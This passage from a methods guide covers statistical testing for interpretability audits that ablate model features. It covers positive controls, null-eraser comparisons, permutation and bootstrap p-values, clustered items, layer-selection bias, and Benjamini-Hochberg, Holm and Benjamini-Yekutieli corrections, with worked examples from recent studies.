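Positive controls can also show which of a study's negative results are informative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoder features matter specifically for predicting the word associated with them. Its positive control removes the direction that most directly raises the model's score for that word. The test detected 90% of these directions in two settings with the language model Pythia-160M. The control failed in two other settings, with Pythia-410M, because removing the directions often had the wrong relative effect.

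In the Pythia-160M settings, the test supported 40% of the features and none of the matched controls, which were other features with similar activity. The test usually detects strong effects in these settings, so many of the remaining 60% probably lack a strong specific role. In the Pythia-410M settings, it supported 42% and 58% of the features, against 2% and 0% of the controls. These positive results are still valid because they exceeded their nulls, but a negative result in these settings is not evidence that a feature lacks a specific role.

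A positive control should be about as strong as the effects the audit is meant to find. The direction with the most direct influence on a word is easy to detect, and a test that detects it 90% of the time may still miss a feature with a tenth of its influence. For a finer check, Luo and colleagues propose inserting directions with a known degree of alignment to the effective one and reporting how much alignment the test needs to detect them.

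### Rules for passing

Studies differ in what they count as beating the null. Suppose a feature is unused and erasing it does the same kind of damage as the null erasures, so its drop is one more draw from the null distribution. That drop will exceed a single null drop half the time, and the average of many null drops about half the time. In a panel of 63 such features, about 31 would pass either rule. If the rule instead requires a drop above the 95th percentile of many null drops, about three would pass.

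The average of the null draws is a poor benchmark when the draws vary a lot. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. The researchers identified six of its 16 attention heads as important and switched off the rest. With only those six, the network scored an AUROC of 0.953, compared with an average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six. But the random scores had a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight of the 200 sets did at least as well as the chosen heads. This put the chosen heads at the 96th percentile, which passes a 95% threshold but not a stricter one such as 99%.

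In a reverse experiment, Rozanova and colleagues deleted everything except a few random directions and measured the model's accuracy. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes preserved full accuracy and sometimes left it much lower. A researcher who drew only one such baseline could therefore conclude by chance either that a few random directions are enough to preserve accuracy or that they are not.

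Even with milder edits, one draw can change the sign of a small effect. Kousar and Zia found that, in their smallest MambaVision model, the extra damage from real ablations relative to their nulls, averaged over all blocks, ranged from −0.049 to +0.014 percentage points depending on the permutation. They averaged ten permutations for each block and compared real and null edits on the same images, which removes variation due to image difficulty.

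Estimating a high percentile also requires enough draws. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares each steering vector with the 97.5th percentile of only 20 null vectors. That threshold lies between the two highest null results, so the chance that a meaningless vector exceeds it is between 1 in 21 and 2 in 21, or about 5% to 10%, rather than the nominal 2.5%. The paper therefore treats the comparison as descriptive. The number of draws matters even more when an audit needs a p-value for every cell.

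Subtracting the average null drop from the real drop estimates how much of the damage is specific to the feature. The real drop's percentile among the null drops shows whether that excess is larger than chance would produce. With a large test set, a feature can exceed the 95th percentile even when the excess is too small to matter.

A drop that fails to clear the percentile may still include a real excess, because the test may be imprecise. Before their main runs, Kousar and Zia therefore decided to count an excess below 0.10 percentage points as negligible. The 90% confidence interval for the smallest MambaVision model ran from −0.044 to +0.016, entirely within that margin. They then applied the test to DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. Real ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than their nulls, respectively, so the method could detect an excess.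 But an absolute margin is easy to meet when ablating any one block does little damage. Ablating a MambaVision block did only 0.34 points of damage on average, and as a share of that damage, the model's excess was about as large as Swin-T's.

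## Putting a p-value on each cell

Each cell needs a p-value as well as an estimated margin over the null erasers, to show how easily chance could have produced a margin that large. The p-value depends on the null hypothesis the researcher tests and on the sources of chance the calculation includes.

### Two null hypotheses

An audit can test whether a drop in accuracy is larger than zero or larger than the drop from a null eraser. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test items correctly. Erasing a feature turns 50 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, leaving 880 correct. Testing this drop against zero gives a p-value of about 0.01. A null eraser leaves 885 correct, and its results differ from the real eraser's on 65 items. Testing the five-item difference between the two erasers gives a p-value of about 0.3.

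The first result is evidence that the edit harmed the model. Only the second bears on whether the feature mattered, and it provides almost no evidence that it did. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* computes its p-values against zero. It also requires the drop to exceed the drop from a random eraser, but gives no p-value for that comparison.

### Resampling the test items

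The usual way to get a p-value for either hypothesis is the paired bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would vary with a different set of test items. The researcher draws 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 test items, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. The same draw serves for the intact, erased and null-erased models, and the researcher recomputes their scores and the difference of interest. After $B$ draws, with $\delta_j$ for the difference in draw $j$,

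$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \delta_j \le 0\}}{1 + B}$$

This also works for scores that are not averages over items, such as AUROC. Using the same draw of items for the intact and erased models matters because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so much of the chance variation cancels. In the example, drawing items separately for each model would raise the p-value against zero from about 0.01 to about 0.08.

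The resampled differences scatter around the observed difference rather than zero, so the formula only approximates a p-value. The approximation is good if the scatter is roughly symmetric and would be about as wide under the null hypothesis.

A more serious limit is that the bootstrap covers variation between items but not between erasers. Suppose null drops vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the test set is so large that the standard error from the items is only 0.1 points. About 31% of unused features will have a drop at least 0.25 points above the average null drop. A bootstrap against that average would give all of them a p-value below 0.01, because 0.25 points is 2.5 standard errors. The excess would recur on new items, but an arbitrary eraser would often produce one as large.

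### Ranking the real drop among null draws

A rank test covers the variation between erasers. The researcher runs $m$ null erasers and counts the number $b$ whose drop is at least as large as the real one, including ties. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

If the feature is unused and the null erasers are well matched, the real drop is one more draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to take any of the $m + 1$ ranks, so its chance of being among the top $b+1$ is $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

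*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that $b/m$, which many researchers have used instead, produces too many false positives at the usual thresholds. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a feature passes under $b/m$ if it ranks first or second out of 21, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time.

The error grows with the number of tests because $b/m$ can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. If no gene has an effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them, since zero times any number is zero. In an audit of 945 cells with 100 null draws each, about nine unused features would get a p-value of zero.

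*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the add-one formula and explains the added 1 as a count of the original, unshuffled data. If the researcher includes that data among the draws, the fraction of draws that match or beat the real result is already a correct p-value.

A small sample also limits how low the p-value can go. If five of ten participants have a diagnosis, there are only 252 ways to assign the diagnoses, so drawing more shuffles cannot lower the p-value much below 1/252, or about 0.004. When random shuffles can repeat, the add-one formula gives p-values that are slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth calculate that it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when 1,000 distinct results are possible.

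### How many draws are enough

The add-one test is valid with any number of null draws, but with $m$ draws its p-value can never be lower than $1/(m+1)$. That limit determined most of the results in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026). The paper studies attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the input. Other researchers had searched such models for "visual heads" that attend to the part of an image a question is about.

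Kadir and Sonntag ran the search in 12 settings, combining two types of question, three places from which to read a head's attention, and two image collections. In each setting they selected 100 heads. To test whether the model depends on these heads, they blocked them from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell on 400 multiple-choice questions. They then subtracted the fall for images that did not show the answer. The null draws for each setting were 20 random sets of 100 heads, with the same number of heads in each layer.

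With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The study corrected for the 12 settings with Holm's method, which limits the family-wise error rate. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The smallest possible adjusted value was therefore 0.57, so no setting could have reached significance. The study then ran 250 random sets for two of the settings. The selected heads beat all 250 in both, which gave each setting a p-value of 1/251, or 0.004, and an adjusted value of 0.048.

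| Settings | Random sets | p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that ask for an object ("Find the truck.") and read attention from the question's words | 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| Five others that read it from the question or the generated answer | 20 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| One that reads it from the generated answer | 20 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| Four that read it from the last word of the prompt | 20 | 0.38 to 1.0 | 1.0 |

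Only the first two settings survived correction, and the rest failed for different reasons. The four last-word settings showed no sign of an effect. The five in the second row beat every random set they faced but could not pass with only 20 draws. In a further experiment on grids of four photographs, the same five beat all 100 random sets, but even that p-value of 1/101 would be 0.12 after multiplying by 12. Their failure to pass therefore doesn't show that the model can do without those heads.

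Passing Holm's first step requires at least 239 draws with 12 tests and 1,259 with the 63 features of an EEG panel. False-discovery rules can require fewer when many cells pass. A sensible way to save computing time is to run a few draws in every cell, then a larger number, fixed in advance, in cells where no null draw produced a larger drop than the feature. Some researchers instead fit a normal curve to a few null drops and take a very small p-value from its tail, but 20 draws contain almost no information about the shape of that tail.

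A rank p-value also does not measure the size of the effect. The two surviving sets scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above their null averages, but a set barely above the highest of 250 draws would get the same p-value of 0.004. In the grid experiment, one last-word set scored only 0.004, where the maximum was 0.716. This trivial effect still beat all 100 random sets because they all scored almost exactly zero. Its 95% interval over the test items, −0.001 to 0.009, included zero. An audit therefore needs both the rank test and an interval over items.

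### Items that come in groups

Resampling single items assumes that they are independent. Recordings from one person are not, and neither are questions about one passage of text. If each subject contributes $k$ items and the per-item drops of one subject have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average drop is larger than for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (k - 1)\,r$$

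With 20 items per subject and a within-subject correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. A test set of 1,000 items from 50 subjects then carries as much information as 95 independent items. Confidence intervals that account for the correlation are wider by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. If a drop is 3.2 standard errors above zero when items are treated as independent, with a p-value of 0.0006, it is one standard error above zero after the correction, with a p-value of 0.16.

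The relevant correlation is between the changes in score that the erasure causes, not between the scores themselves. Some subjects are harder to classify than others, but subtracting the erased score from the intact one cancels much of that difference. An erasure may still lower the scores for some subjects much more than for others.

The remedy is to resample subjects, keeping each subject's items together. With few subjects, a sign-flip test is safer than the bootstrap. The researcher averages the drop within each subject and, under the null hypothesis, treats each average as equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the share of all sign combinations that give a result at least as large as the observed one.

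*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested whether the language model Mistral-7B uses a respondent's demographic identity when it predicts survey answers. For each of six pairs of attributes, such as race and political ideology, Robbani chose 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair of groups, for 240 items. The experiment replaced one group's activations at a given layer with the other group's and measured how far the predicted answers moved towards the second group's real answers. The experiment replaces activations rather than erasing information from them, but the statistics are the same.

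For race and ideology at layer 11, Robbani found that the average movement was 4.55 standard errors above a control when treating the 240 items as independent, and 3.22 when treating each pair of groups as the unit. This implies a design effect of about 2, which roughly halves the effective sample. With 20 items per group, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05.

### Prompts, seeds and subjects

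Subjects are only one source of variation that extra items cannot average out. If an audit uses several prompts, several networks trained from different random seeds and several subjects, and their effects simply add up, the variance of the average drop is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{subject}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\text{number of items}}$$

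where $P$, $S$ and $N$ are the numbers of prompts, seeds and subjects. More items shrink only the last term. An audit with one prompt cannot even estimate the first, so its p-value applies to that prompt alone.

The prompt term can be very large. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes meant to measure how well a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe from the difference between average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël paired six wordings of each kind to make 36 probes, keeping the task text identical. Across four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 probes and negative for 15. Pairing the same evaluation wording with three different ordinary-use wordings gave correlations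 of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between model and prompt accounted for 13.4 times as much variance as the interaction between model and item. On a scale from 0 to 1, Noël calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.018 for a study with one prompt. The coefficient would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompts. Four models are too few to estimate these figures precisely, and the figures concern probe scores rather than erasure drops. Still, an audit that compares models should vary its prompts before it adds items.

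Unstated details of the method can also affect the results. Noël scored 12 implementations that all fitted the published description of the probe, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. A p-value from a single implementation does not reflect this variance.

A claim about one released network can be tested on that network alone, but a claim that networks trained this way use the feature requires testing networks trained from several seeds. Across Jiang's four copies of Mamba, the drops on the parity task had a standard deviation of 40 points, so one copy is not enough to support the broader claim. With four copies, a one-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06, so at least five are needed to get below 0.05.

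### Choosing the layer before the test

If a researcher tests an unused feature at 32 layers and reports the lowest p-value, that value has an 81% chance of falling below 0.05 when the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

The simplest protection is to choose the layer without looking at the drops on the test set. For example, an auditor can pick the layer where the probe scored best on validation data and test the erasure there on separate data. An auditor who instead searches for the layer with the largest drop has to include the same search in the null, as with the probe. A max-statistic test does this by comparing the observed maximum drop over all layers with the maximum from each null draw or sign flip. The test keeps the correlation between layers because each sign flip applies to every layer.

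Robbani applied this correction to the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, first with single items as the unit and then with pairs of groups. Robbani also tested layer 11 alone, which was chosen earlier in the study without using any replacement results.

| Attributes | Best of 32 layers, by item | Best of 32 layers, by pair | Layer 11 only, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
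| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.27 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Four of the six attribute pairs seemed to have a layer where the model uses identity when items were the unit, but none did when pairs of groups were the unit. The race and ideology row shows how much searching for the best layer can raise a p-value. Layer 11 was also the best layer in the pair-level search, so the same measurement, 3.22 standard errors above the control, had a p-value of 0.066 with the search taken into account and 0.0020 without it. The 0.0020 was the only result that remained significant after correcting for the 12 tests Robbani ran at fixed layers.

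Ranking layers by average movement would again have picked out different layers. For race and religion, the average was highest at layers 7 and 10 (0.0030 and 0.0026), but it varied too much between items to pass. Layer 1 passed with a smaller, steadier movement of 0.0010. For religion and party, layer 8 passed, although layers 11 and 12 had larger averages. Education and income had the largest average in the study, but no layer passed. Robbani counts these as three wrong localisations that the tests prevented, but "unsupported" would be more accurate than "wrong", because failing a test with 12 pairs does not show that a layer is irrelevant. Layers 1 and 8 passed only when items were the unit of analysis, so they are also unsupported at the pair level.

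### What a non-significant drop allows

A non-significant drop can reflect true disuse, an imprecise test or a redundant copy of the information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of the last case. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node holds a 1. Setting one node to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input, but setting both to 0 makes the output wrong whenever the input is 1. A study that tested the nodes one at a time would find an accuracy drop of exactly zero for each, however many inputs it used.

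An equivalence margin, like the 0.10 points that Kousar and Zia set in advance, can separate an imprecise test from a small drop. An audit might set it at a tenth of the drop from a positive control. With a margin of 1 point for the excess over the average null drop, the possible results include these:

| 90% interval for the excess (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1.4 to 3.0 | The excess is large enough to matter |
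| 0.3 to 0.9 | There is an excess, but it is negligible |
| −0.3 to 0.7 | Any excess is negligible |
| −2.3 to 2.7 | The test was too imprecise |

The last two rows have the same estimate, 0.2 points, and both are non-significant, but only the first of the two supports a claim of little or no effect. A 90% interval is the right width because each end corresponds to a one-sided test at 0.05. The interval should account for groups and prompts in the same way as the p-value. The margin should also be wider than the usual spread of the null drops, or many unused features will not qualify as negligible.

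Two of the last-word settings that Kadir and Sonntag tested show the difference in real data. Both scored −0.002, and neither score was significant, but the 95% interval ran from −0.008 to 0.004 for the first and from −0.035 to 0.032 for the second. With a margin of 0.01, the first result would count as negligible and the second as inconclusive, because the second interval extends nearly to 0.036, the score of a setting that beat all its random sets.

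Showing that an effect is negligible often takes more data than finding a large one. In the example at the start of this section, the difference between the real and null erasers had a standard error of 0.8 points. If the true excess is zero, the standard error must be about 0.4 points for the upper end of the interval to have an 80% chance of falling below 1 point. That takes about 4,000 independent items, or about 42,000 if they come in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

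The margin cannot show whether the model doesn't use a feature or has a redundant copy of it, because both produce a small drop. Telling these cases apart requires a different intervention, such as erasing the feature at several layers or positions at once. In the two-node example, setting one node to 1 instead of 0 also works, because the output becomes 1 even when the input is 0.

In Robbani's study, changing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's answers more for education and income than for any other attributes, but no single layer passed the test. The test had little power with 12 pairs of groups, and the information may also be spread over many layers. Neither problem has been resolved. For age and party, Robbani replaced activations at two layers together, and the p-value barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.016, which is weak evidence against a backup copy there. Nobody has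 yet run the two-layer test for education and income.

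## Correcting across many cells

Once every cell has a p-value, researchers need a rule for deciding which results to accept as significant. They use several rules, because the kinds of error that are tolerable vary between studies and because the tests in an audit are rarely independent.

### Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

Suppose a rule accepts $R$ cells as findings and $V$ of them are false. The two error rates from the dead salmon study, the family-wise error rate (FWER) and the false discovery rate (FDR), are then

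$$\text{FWER} = P(V \geq 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,\, 1)}\right]$$

The FDR is the expected share of findings that are false, with the share set to zero when a study has no findings. If no cell has a real effect, every finding is false, so the share is either 0 or 1 and the FDR equals the FWER. When some cells have real effects, the FDR can be much lower. An audit with 95 real findings and 5 false ones has a false share of 5%, but a rule that regularly produces such results has an FWER near 100%.

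In *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024) consider the FDR more appropriate for large exploratory studies and describe FWER control as the norm in validation studies. Most audits are exploratory, since they screen dozens of features to find which ones to examine further.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), published in 1995, limits the FDR. For $m$ p-values and a chosen level $q$, it has four steps:

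1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with its own threshold, $qk/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept that p-value and every smaller one.

Suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.016, 0.019, 0.024, 0.031, 0.20, 0.38, 0.61 and 0.90. For the six below 0.05, the table gives the thresholds at $q = 0.05$ and the thresholds under two stricter rules.

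| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 |

Uncorrected testing accepts all six. BH accepts the first five, because rank 5 is the last rank whose p-value meets its threshold. These include 0.016, even though it exceeds its own threshold of 0.015.

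The BH rule is easier to understand from the cut-off than from the ranks. With $m$ tests, a cut-off at $t$ should produce at most about $mt$ false findings. Dividing $mt$ by the number of accepted p-values estimates the share that are false findings. At a cut-off of 0.016 the estimate is 10 × 0.016 / 3, or 5.3%. At 0.024 it is 10 × 0.024 / 5, or 4.8%, and at 0.031 it rises to 5.2%. BH uses the largest cut-off at which the estimate is no more than $q$. The estimate is conservative because it counts all $m$ cells as true nulls. If the tests are independent and a share $\pi_0$ of the cells are true nulls, the FDR is $\pi_0 q$. With $q$ = 5% and real effects in half the cells, the FDR is 2.5%.

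A feature's result therefore depends on the other features in the list. If the p-values of 0.019 and 0.024 had both been 0.30, BH would have accepted only the first two features, and the feature at 0.016 would have failed. Adding five positive controls with p-values near zero would raise the threshold for the feature at 0.031 to 0.037, and that feature would pass, so positive controls belong outside the correction. A researcher may also leave out features that failed the probing step, as long as that step did not use the test data.

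### Stricter rules

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $q/m$, here 0.005, and accepts two features. Holm's method, which Kadir and Sonntag used, compares the smallest p-value with $q/m$, the next with $q/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It accepts the same two features, because the third p-value, 0.016, exceeds its threshold of 0.0063. Both methods limit the FWER regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Holm's method never accepts fewer features than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that a reader can check one p-value without seeing the rest.

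The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY), from 2001, limits the FDR under any dependence. It runs BH with $q$ divided by

$$H_m = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

For ten tests, the divisor $H_m$ is 2.93, which lowers the level from 5% to 1.7% and leaves one finding. The divisor rises to 4.7 for a panel of 63 features and 7.4 for 945 cells. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that this protection typically reduces power considerably.

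In the example, BY accepts fewer features than Holm's method, although Holm's method limits the stricter error rate. BY accepts more only when many p-values are small. With 63 features, its thresholds are higher than Holm's from rank 6 to rank 58. Auditors who expect only a handful of findings, or who test a short list of features chosen in advance, should use Holm's method. BH suits a broad screen in which a few false findings do little harm. BY suits a broad screen when researchers want a guarantee that holds under any dependence between the tests.

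### Correlated features and shared test items

BH's guarantee holds if the p-values of the true nulls are independent of one another and of the remaining p-values. It also holds under a weaker condition, positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). As *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) defines it, take any true null $h$, and any set $D$ of possible results that a result cannot leave when its p-values rise. Then

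$$P(\mathbf{p} \in D \mid p_h = u) \ \text{ must not decrease as } u \text{ increases}$$

Informally, the condition is that a larger p-value for an unused feature never makes small p-values elsewhere more likely. According to *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet it if no correlation is negative, but not otherwise. Two-sided tests fail it whenever the statistics are correlated.

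Tests for an erasure drop are one-sided, and much of the dependence between tests in an audit is positive. All features in a panel share the same test items, and erasing two similar features removes nearly the same directions and so flips nearly the same predictions. In the EEG audit, some groups of frequency features have correlations above 0.8. Null erasers can add to the dependence: if an audit compares every feature in a panel with the same few null erasers, and those happen to cause only small drops, all the p-values will be too small.

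Negative dependence can also arise. Suppose erasing one feature makes a seizure detector output "seizure" more often, and erasing another makes it do so less often. In a test set that happens to contain few seizures, the first erasure will look more harmful than it is and the second less harmful. An auditor therefore can't assume PRDS.

Until 2026, most statisticians believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controlled the false discovery rate (FDR) for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with an example found by a language model, GPT-5.6 Pro. In the example, BH run at a level of 1% has an FDR above 1.04%. One random factor shared by all the tests moves the true nulls in one direction and the real effects in the other. Most of the excess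 comes from rare data sets in which the factor makes the nulls look stronger and the real effects weaker. When the factor is between 3 and 4 standard deviations above its mean, which happens in about one in 760 data sets, Dobriban's bounds imply that the share of discoveries that are false averages at least 38%.

An excess of 0.04 percentage points is harmless, but other correlations can produce a larger one. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed correlations that raise the FDR at a nominal level of 5% to about 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. The one-sided case requires unused features whose test statistics correlate positively with one another and negatively with those of the used features.

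Nobody knows the exact worst-case FDR for normally distributed tests. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of tests and that shrinks to zero with $q$. This bound is too loose to help much at the levels and sizes of a typical audit. For one-sided tests at 5%, with every null true, it allows an FDR of 63%. The older Benjamini-Yekutieli bound, $\pi_0 q H_m$, is tighter here, at 24% for 63 tests and 37% for 945. Real data are unlikely to come near either bound, since Lei's examples had to be constructed deliberately.

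A more practical problem is that the FDR is an average over repeated studies, and correlation makes the share of false discoveries vary widely from study to study. In an extreme case, all 63 features in a panel are copies of one unused feature and share one p-value. BH then accepts all 63 with a probability of 5% and otherwise accepts none. The FDR is 5%, but the share of false discoveries in any single study is either 0% or 100%.

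Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, measured this effect for weaker correlations by simulating 10,000 two-sided tests at a level of 10%, with real effects in a tenth of them. When the tests were independent, the false share of findings averaged 9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A typical correlation of only 0.1 between tests left the average at 9% but raised the standard deviation to 5.2 points. The average changes little largely because false findings and total findings rise together, which keeps their ratio from growing much. Sun's theory covers weak correlation and studies in which BH accepts a sizeable fraction of the tests. Correlations of 0.8 are well outside it, and the false share should vary more there.

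Sun also estimates the false share of a particular data set from the spread of its test statistics. Across 1,000 realistic data sets, the estimate correlated at 0.96 with the true share. A panel of 63 features probably has too few tests for this to work well. It is simpler to merge near-duplicate features before testing, or to report them as one finding.

### Which cells to correct together

A family is the set of tests that are corrected together. An audit of 15 panels can treat each panel as a family or pool all the cells into one, and either choice can give misleading results.

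Suppose none of the 15 panels contains a real effect and the panels are independent. Running BH at 5% within each panel gives each a 5% chance of a false finding, so the chance of at least one across the audit is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%. Since every finding is false, 54% is also the FDR of the whole audit. Running BH once on the pooled cells would bring the FDR down to 5%.

Pooling fails in a different situation. Suppose one panel has 63 features, of which 50 have strong effects, and a second panel of 63 has none. BH on all 126 cells settles at a cut-off $t$ that satisfies

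$$t = \frac{0.05\,(50 + 76t)}{126}$$

because it accepts the 50 real effects and a fraction $t$ of the 76 nulls. The solution is about 0.0205, which puts 63 × 0.0205, or about 1.3, false findings in the empty panel. The chance of at least one there is about 73%, compared with 5% if the researcher had corrected the panel separately. The overall false share is only about 3%, so the pooled FDR is fine, but every finding reported for the second network is false. Pooling also hurts the first panel, whose cut-off would have been 0.040 on its own. A weaker effect with a p-value of 0.03 would pass there and fail in the pooled analysis.

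*Simultaneous inference* (2008) argues that the best reason to pool tests is to have as many as possible, since its method estimates the null distribution from the data. It also shows that controlling a Bayesian version of the FDR at $q$ within each class of tests controls it at $q$ across the whole collection. The 15 empty panels show that this does not hold for BH's version.

The choice should depend on whether the claim is about one panel, such as "this network relies on these features for sleep staging", or about the whole pool, such as "two thirds of all cells show use". Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, give an example in which the proportion of false findings is much higher in the pool than in the average family. Of 40 families, 36 have one correct finding each, and four have five correct and five false findings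 each. The proportion of false findings averages 5% across families but is 26% (20 of 76) in the pool.

They also describe a problem with correcting panels separately. Researchers usually discuss only the panels with findings. A panel with no real effects is therefore discussed only if it produces a false finding, and all of its findings are false. To correct for this, they multiply the error level within each selected panel by the fraction of panels selected. If a researcher selects 3 of 15 panels, the correction within each should use 3/15 of 5%, or 1%. This keeps the share of findings that are false, averaged over the selected panels, below 5%.

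*Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) builds on this to get a two-level, or hierarchical, correction for genetic studies. Applied to an audit, it first gives each panel one p-value for the hypothesis that the panel contains no real effect:

$$p_{\text{panel}} = \min_k \frac{m\, p_{(k)}}{k}$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value in the panel. This is the Simes p-value, and it is at or below $q$ exactly when BH at level $q$ would accept something in the panel. BH then runs across the 15 panel p-values to select panels, and runs again inside each selected panel at the reduced level.

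The hierarchical method handles both difficult cases. With 15 empty, independent panels, the chance of any false finding is back to 5%. In the pair with one rich and one empty panel, the empty panel passes the first stage only 5% of the time. However, the method misses more moderate effects. If the ten-feature example were one of 15 panels, and nine of those panels passed the first stage, the level within it would be 3%, and BH would accept two features instead of five.

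Benjamini and Bogomolov's proof for this kind of selection assumes that families are independent. Panels for several networks tested on the same recordings are not independent, so the guarantee is only approximate for them.

### The fewest findings BH can report

The lowest possible p-value from $B$ resamples or null draws, $1/(B+1)$, also limits how few findings BH can report. To accept $k$ findings, BH needs the $k$-th smallest p-value to be at most $qk/m$, so

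$$\frac{1}{B+1} \leq \frac{qk}{m} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad k \geq \frac{m}{q\,(B+1)}$$

BH therefore accepts either nothing or at least $m/(q(B+1))$ findings. With the EEG audit's 63 features per panel, 5% level and 128 resamples, this is 63 / (0.05 × 129) = 9.8, so the minimum is 10. If a network relied on five features, BH could not accept any of them, however large their drops, unless at least five other features in the panel also had small p-values. Pooling all 945 cells would raise the minimum to 147, and using BY within a panel would raise it to 47.

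The limit disappears at $B = m/q - 1$, which for one panel is 1,259 draws, the same number that Holm's first step requires. Even then, a p-value near the limit depends on very few draws, so *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends $100m$ draws per test, which gives a p-value of $1/m$ a relative error of about 10%. For 63 features, that means 6,300 null erasures per feature, each requiring its own run through the test set.

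Adaptive methods reduce this cost by spending draws where they matter. In the simplest version from Fischer and colleagues, the researcher sets a number $h$, runs null erasers one at a time, and gives up on a feature once $h$ of them have done at least as much damage as the real erasure. Before that point, if $L$ of the first $t$ null erasers have done so, the p-value is

$$p_t = \frac{h}{t + h - L}$$

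This is the p-value the feature would have if every further null eraser beat it, so stopping early cannot understate the p-value. The researcher can run BH on the current p-values at any time and stop drawing null erasers for the features it declares significant.

Each feature needs fewer draws when there are more findings. With $h = 10$ and a panel of 63 features, if 30 features have not lost to any null eraser, their BH threshold is 0.024 and each needs 410 draws. If only one feature has not lost, it needs 12,590. Setting $h = 1$ cuts these figures to 41 and 1,259, but a single unlucky draw then ends the test for a feature. Fischer and colleagues proved that BH still controls the FDR with this version if the p-values from unlimited draws would be independent or PRDS.

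*A constructive approach to selective risk control* (2024) computes coarse p-values first and refines them only for the tests that BH has not yet eliminated. For $m$ tests, the total number of draws grows roughly as $m \log^2 m$, compared with $m^2$ under a fixed rule such as $100m$ draws per test.

### Features used in several models

Audits of several networks often end with a list of features that all of them use. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, for example, counts a feature as strongly supported on a task when it passes in all three networks. Correcting each panel separately does not control the error rate of this combined claim.

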